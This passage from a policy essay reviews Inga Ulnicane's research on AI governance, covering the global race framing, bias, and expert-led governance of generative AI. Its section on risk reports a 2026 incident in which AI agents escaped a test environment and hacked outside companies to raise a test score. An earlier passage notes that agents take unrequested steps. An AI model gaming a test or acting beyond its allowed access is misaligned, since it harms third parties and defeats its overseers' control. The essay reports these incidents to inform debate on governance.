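RAISE is also a practical test of the other lessons. According to its *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* page, one of its working groups lists responsible innovation among its subjects. But the scheme relies on donated models, computing and data, and the first contributors include Nvidia and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors must pledge support beyond their direct commercial interests. Whether that is enough to prevent capture will depend on who decides what the researchers get.

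The fifth lesson concerns ethics. Most AI guidelines follow the model of biomedical ethics, with a short list of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Ulnicane and colleagues point out that biomedical ethics assumes the research is worth doing, since it looks for cures, and concentrates on protecting patients. With AI, someone first has to ask whether a system is desirable at all. They recommend computing ethics, the co-authors' own field, whose specialists have worked on privacy, trust and autonomy for decades. They admit that the medical model has the advantage of working institutions, such as research ethics committees. A laboratory that switched to computing ethics would still need someone with the power to reject projects.

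The last lesson is to use Responsible Innovation, because principles alone don't show how to find out what society needs or what to do about it. Its four dimensions include methods ranging from foresight exercises to citizen conferences, and a response can go as far as regulation or a moratorium. People have mostly applied it in single projects and laboratories, and the co-authors want to connect it with national and international policy. The ethics team's difficulties in the Human Brain Project support this view.

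These reasons are plausible, but they rest on a literature review. The co-authors do not trace a technology's development to see whether, for example, Responsible Innovation made nanotechnology safer or more useful. They call the lessons starting points and admit that each has limitations.

### Is AI too different?

All six lessons assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for experience with them to help. To show that some people deny this, Ulnicane and colleagues quote a 2016 European Parliament document, which argues that robots will change society too much for anyone to take information technology, the internet or mobile phones as "a starting point for reflection".

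The document is a study that the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans wrote for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, and it carries a notice that the opinions are her own. Her claim is narrower than the quotation suggests. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) was writing about a future in which every home and business has an autonomous robot. She added that many areas of law, including copyright, were coping well and needed only small adjustments. She was more worried about civil liability, because a machine might cause damage that nobody could easily trace to a human mistake.

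Her point about liability is stronger in 2026 than when she made it. The draft resolution she reviewed defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control. AI agents now come close to that without a robot's body. They carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and they sometimes take steps that neither the developer nor the user asked for. Methods for governing earlier technologies, such as nanotechnology, assume that people choose what the technology does, so influencing those people is enough. With an autonomous agent, somebody also has to control the system itself, and experience with governing nanotechnology offers little guidance on how.

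Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022) concede in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI affects more areas of society than most technologies. They write that nanotechnology and the life sciences raised questions about health and the economy, while AI also affects the political system, the labour market and the welfare state.

They reply that two technologies can share governance problems without being identical. With any emerging technology, governments have to act before they know the consequences, decide whom to consult and stop the best-funded groups from taking over. These problems don't depend on how the technology works internally. The British parliamentary group took a similar view in 2017. It described inequality, bias and abuse of power as old problems that AI was bringing back to attention, and automated decisions and possible catastrophic security threats as new ones.

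The reply works well for the lessons about participation, the role of the state and the aims of policy. Deciding who sets an agent's limits is more urgent when the agent acts by itself, and Olson's warning about organised interests applies to that decision as much as to any other. The reply works less well for controlling the agents themselves, because policymakers need technical knowledge that they cannot get from older fields. Nevejans's own method of going through the law area by area and asking where existing rules still work seems better than a general verdict on whether AI is unique.

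Responsible Innovation may be the hardest approach to apply to AI, because companies fund most of the leading AI research themselves. The EU funded the Human Brain Project, so it could make an ethics programme part of the research. Public funders don't have that influence over research that companies fund, and a government that wanted it would probably have to legislate.

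## Power in AI policy: bias, the global race and generative AI

Governments considering binding rules for AI companies often hold back for fear that other countries will get ahead. Ulnicane has criticised this thinking since 2022. In much of her later work, she examines who gains power when policymakers describe AI's problems in a particular way.

### The race between countries

In the opinion piece *Against the new space race*, Ulnicane (2022) objects to comparing AI to the twentieth-century space race. In this comparison, superpowers compete to develop AI, and one wins most of the benefits while everyone else falls behind.

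She thinks the story wrongly treats technology as a zero-sum game, in which one country gains only what another loses. It also puts pressure on governments to regulate less, because any rule looks like a handicap, and it draws attention to high technology and away from social problems. She cites the economist Paul Krugman, who argued in 1994 that countries do not compete as companies do, since one country's growth usually helps its trading partners. She also cites the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in 1977 why a nation that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its ghettos.

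Americans who favour competition mainly worry about China. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, describes a bipartisan consensus that losing to China would threaten the country's economy and security. The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* recounts that the US government called its July 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race". On autonomous weapons, the US National Security Commission on AI argued against the United States giving them up alone while its enemies kept developing them.

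The argument about weapons is the hardest for Ulnicane to answer. Krugman was writing about trade, where a country can get richer when its rival does. But a country becomes less safe when its rival gets better weapons, however the situation is described. The same argument can also lead to cooperation, though. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on cooperation in AI governance, reports the commission's reasoning and concludes that only global agreements can prevent an arms race. The article also supports Ulnicane on regulation, since countries may neglect safety and human rights in the hope of helping their own companies. If every country does this, all end up with weaker protection and none gains an advantage.

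Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, also calls the arms race story "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. But she recommends the space race as a model because the rivals agreed on rules. In 1967, while both were still trying to reach the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The space race is therefore more encouraging for cooperation than Ulnicane's use of it suggests.

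Some countries already cooperate on AI. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes forums in which countries apply AI to shared problems without adopting the same regulations, and thinks Western policymakers overlook these forums because they look only at the United States and China. *AI Technologies and International Relations* similarly argues that anyone who thinks of AI as an arms race will treat the great powers as the actors that matter.

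### Two explanations of bias

With Aini Aden, Ulnicane turned to inequality within societies. For *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy* (2023), they went back to the 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and selected those that discuss bias in some depth. A few of the 49 never mention it, and several mention it only in passing. The selection includes the annual reports of the AI Now Institute, a report by France's data protection agency and a review of the British AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti.

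"Bias" has two meanings in these documents. In statistics, it can mean that a sample misrepresents the population. For instance, a face recognition system trained mostly on one racial group will be less accurate for others. In ordinary speech, it means prejudice. AI Now warned in 2017 that some people have an interest in sticking to the statistical meaning because it sounds neutral.

Ulnicane and Aden distinguish two policy frames for bias in AI. In the technical frame, AI can correct human bias, for example by screening job applications more fairly than a manager would. If the AI is biased, developers can fix it with better data and algorithms. In the social frame, a biased system reflects an unequal society and the narrow group of people who build AI, so better data will not be enough.

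The technical and social frames would lead policymakers to respond differently to software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the software overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Those who accept the technical frame would ask for representative data, trials before release and limits on how the software uses its inputs. Those who accept the social frame would also want to know who designed it, whether defendants can challenge a score, and whether the criminal records behind the scores reflect unequal policing. They might decide that courts should not use the software at all.

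Alexandra Chouldechova and others have since proved that if recorded reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect risk score cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and that choice is political even when the software works as its designers intended.

Ulnicane and Aden favour the social frame. They call bias a "wicked problem", meaning a complex social problem that science and technology cannot solve alone. They found hardly any concrete examples of AI removing bias, though they acknowledge that such cases may be difficult to detect. The documents proposed more diverse hiring, training, new regulation and work with other disciplines, but very little to address the social inequalities they named as a cause of bias.

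The two frames are simplified types, as Ulnicane and Aden acknowledge, and some documents use both. Hall and Pesenti, for example, hoped that AI would expose unconscious bias and also wanted a more diverse workforce. The social frame also draws heavily on AI Now, whose reports influenced the French agency, IEEE and the European Commission, so its appearance in several documents is weaker evidence of broad support than it seems. Ulnicane and Aden also rather underrate how quickly the technical remedies can be applied, since a court can test its software this year.

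The documents often list gender, race and age together but rarely discuss how they combine. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed why this matters in 2018 by testing commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems did worst on darker-skinned women, and an average for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have hidden part of the problem.

Ulnicane continued this work in a 2024 article, *Intersectionality in Artificial Intelligence*, which examines four reports devoted to the subject. She and Aden had already seen a risk that officials might set aside such in-depth reports as a concern for women and minorities. She and Tero Erkkilä tried to avoid this in the special issue they edited in 2023 by reversing the usual order. As Ulnicane explains in *Politics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, its nine articles start with groups such as migrants,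 minorities and food couriers and end with global standards.

### From technological fix to governance fix

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led to a series of international meetings and documents on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) examines the first three of these initiatives. The article was published online in July 2024 and then in the 2025 volume of *Policy and Society*.

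The G7 group of rich democracies started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that October. The OECD published several reports on generative AI, including one for the G7. In November the UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries backed a declaration that AI must be "governable", as Hinks (2023) reports in *Bletchley forum calls on companies to play a part in AI safety*. Officials behind the summit and the Hiroshima process spoke of a turning point for humankind, according to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*.

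Ulnicane's argument in *Governance fix for generative AI?* starts from the technological fix, which she had already criticised in early AI policy. In her summary of the article, she says this idea rests on the beliefs that technical solutions are better than political or educational ones, that engineers are the best people to solve social problems, and that the public need not take part. Critics reply that such fixes miss the heart of the problem and create new ones. The fixes remain popular because they let technology companies promote their own interests and politicians put off more difficult work.

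She then applies the same idea to governance itself. In what she calls a governance fix, officials can treat a code of conduct as something that experts design quickly and then put in place. The experts decide which risks to reduce, and nobody asks the public what the technology should be for. For example, a government worried about chatbots in schools could have specialists test them for harmful answers. It would go further if it also asked teachers, parents and pupils whether they wanted chatbots in lessons, and for what.

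Ulnicane saw the debate around the three initiatives as largely about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, versus immediate risks such as discrimination. She objected that both sides focused on what might go wrong, so giving more weight to immediate risks would not resolve her concern. She wanted them to discuss the purpose and direction of AI, including how it could help address major societal challenges.

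She describes the initiatives as polycentric, meaning that several overlapping centres make decisions and work together. The OECD's report for the G7 is an example. But she adds that a few developed countries dominate. All the G7 countries belong to the OECD, so two centres can represent much the same interests. The summit fits this pattern of dominance less well, since China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also backed its declaration. But Britain set the agenda, and more than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

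This leads to what Ulnicane calls the "paradox of generative AI governance", in which the public uses the technology widely but a small circle of experts governs it. Wide use alone doesn't make this a paradox, since millions of people fly and few of them want a say in how engineers certify aircraft. But passengers agree that planes should arrive safely, while people disagree about whether AI should write their news, mark their children's essays or replace their colleagues. That disagreement is a stronger argument for public involvement than wide use is.

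Ulnicane makes a weaker related claim that generative AI is largely pushed by suppliers and that public demand for it is unclear. People who keep using a chatbot clearly want something from it, even if they never asked for a more powerful model.

As an alternative, she proposes that the public help shape AI towards social benefit through Responsible Innovation and polycentric governance, which has many centres of decision-making. A few large companies hold most of the power over generative AI, and she gives governments a special role in correcting this imbalance by enabling wide public participation.

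Her conference papers from Cambridge develop this point. In *The roles of government and power asymmetries*, Ulnicane asks what kind of intervention the state should make, as well as the more usual question of how much it should intervene. A government can regulate, manage risks, fund research, buy AI systems or help the public take part. A ministry that spent heavily on one company's models would be intervening a lot, but it would also make that company more powerful.

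*Beyond the regulatory state?* examines the roles that recent OECD documents on generative AI give the state. Ulnicane finds three main ones: reducing risks, guaranteeing safety and observing. Public participation is largely missing, and she concludes that a state confined to these roles reinforces the power of the big companies. The 49 earlier documents also gave the state the role of involving the public. This difference may partly reflect where the documents came from, since the earlier set included some from parliaments and trade unions, which have more reason than the OECD to ask for public engagement.

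Responsible Innovation may need changes before it can do what Ulnicane wants. In *Ontolytic Effects of AI*, Bylieva and Nordmann (2025) argue that AI breaks up established categories, such as authorship, and so disrupts the foundations of Responsible Innovation. For example, it is harder to hold a public discussion about authors' responsibilities when nobody agrees on who wrote a text. They want to widen the framework rather than abandon it.

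### Is a focus on risk too narrow?

Two years after Ulnicane published her criticism, an incident gave the other side better evidence. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training because of the incident.

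A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes them as saying that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not demand an immediate slowdown, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

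The main arguments for putting experts in charge are speed and knowledge. If an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers, somebody has to stop it within hours, which a citizens' assembly cannot do. Few people outside AI companies can tell whether a test environment is secure. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) therefore recommends that governments give their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, along with technical tools such as shutdown procedures.

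The incident also shows why risk can't simply take second place to purpose. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack other companies, and the public hadn't asked for it. Even if citizens agreed on excellent goals for AI, a system that its developers cannot control might not achieve them.

Still, experts don't need to make every decision in an emergency system. Chatham House wants governments to define in advance the conditions that trigger emergency powers, subject to democratic accountability. That would give parliaments and the public time to debate how much danger is acceptable and who may order a shutdown. Similarly, technical evidence can inform how long a deliberate slowdown should last, but a longer slowdown could delay useful products or medical research, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much delay is acceptable.

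Risk controls can also leave the purpose of the technology unchanged. A model might pass every safety test and still serve no social need. The letter comes closer to Ulnicane's question about direction than the initiatives of 2023 did, because it concerns whether society should be able to choose how fast companies automate AI research. But insiders wrote it, and they ask for tools without specifying a role for the public in using them. Altman said that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. In this view, society must adapt to the technology, which is the same passive role Ulnicane found in the earlier initiatives.

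However, alarm about severe risks has not always weakened the state. British debate about AI regulation at first centred on bias and discrimination, and by 2022 it had produced a light-touch strategy that left AI to existing regulators. Cheung (2025) finds in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that the government changed its approach after the public release of generative AI led to fears of "existential threats". This supports Ulnicane's view that frames affect policy. It also suggests that fear of catastrophe can make a government change course when older concerns have not.

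As a result, those older concerns can get less attention. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, warns against sidestepping AI's effects on journalism, creative work and public debate. These effects develop slowly, without a single moment of crisis, so an institute that acts only on emergencies would probably miss them.

Ulnicane's alternative also assumes that a more influential public would steer AI policy towards social goals. Schiff's study gives some reason to doubt this. He compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with 1,477 from members of the US Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted the messages into frames about innovation, ethics and international competition, then used time-series models to test whether public attention to a frame predicted later attention in Congress.

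It did for AI in general and for innovation, but public messages about ethics had no such effect. This supports Ulnicane's complaint that the public has little say over the social side of AI. But the public posted nearly four times as many messages about innovation as about ethics, while members of Congress wrote about the two almost equally often. On this evidence, politicians who followed the public's lead would have talked less about ethics.

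The figures are limited because people who post about AI are a poor sample of the population, and some of them probably had a commercial interest in it. Schiff also cautions that his methods can show little about causes, and all the messages predate ChatGPT. Ulnicane is asking for organised participation, in which people hear evidence and argue with one another before they reach a view, and counting tweets cannot show what they would decide after that process.
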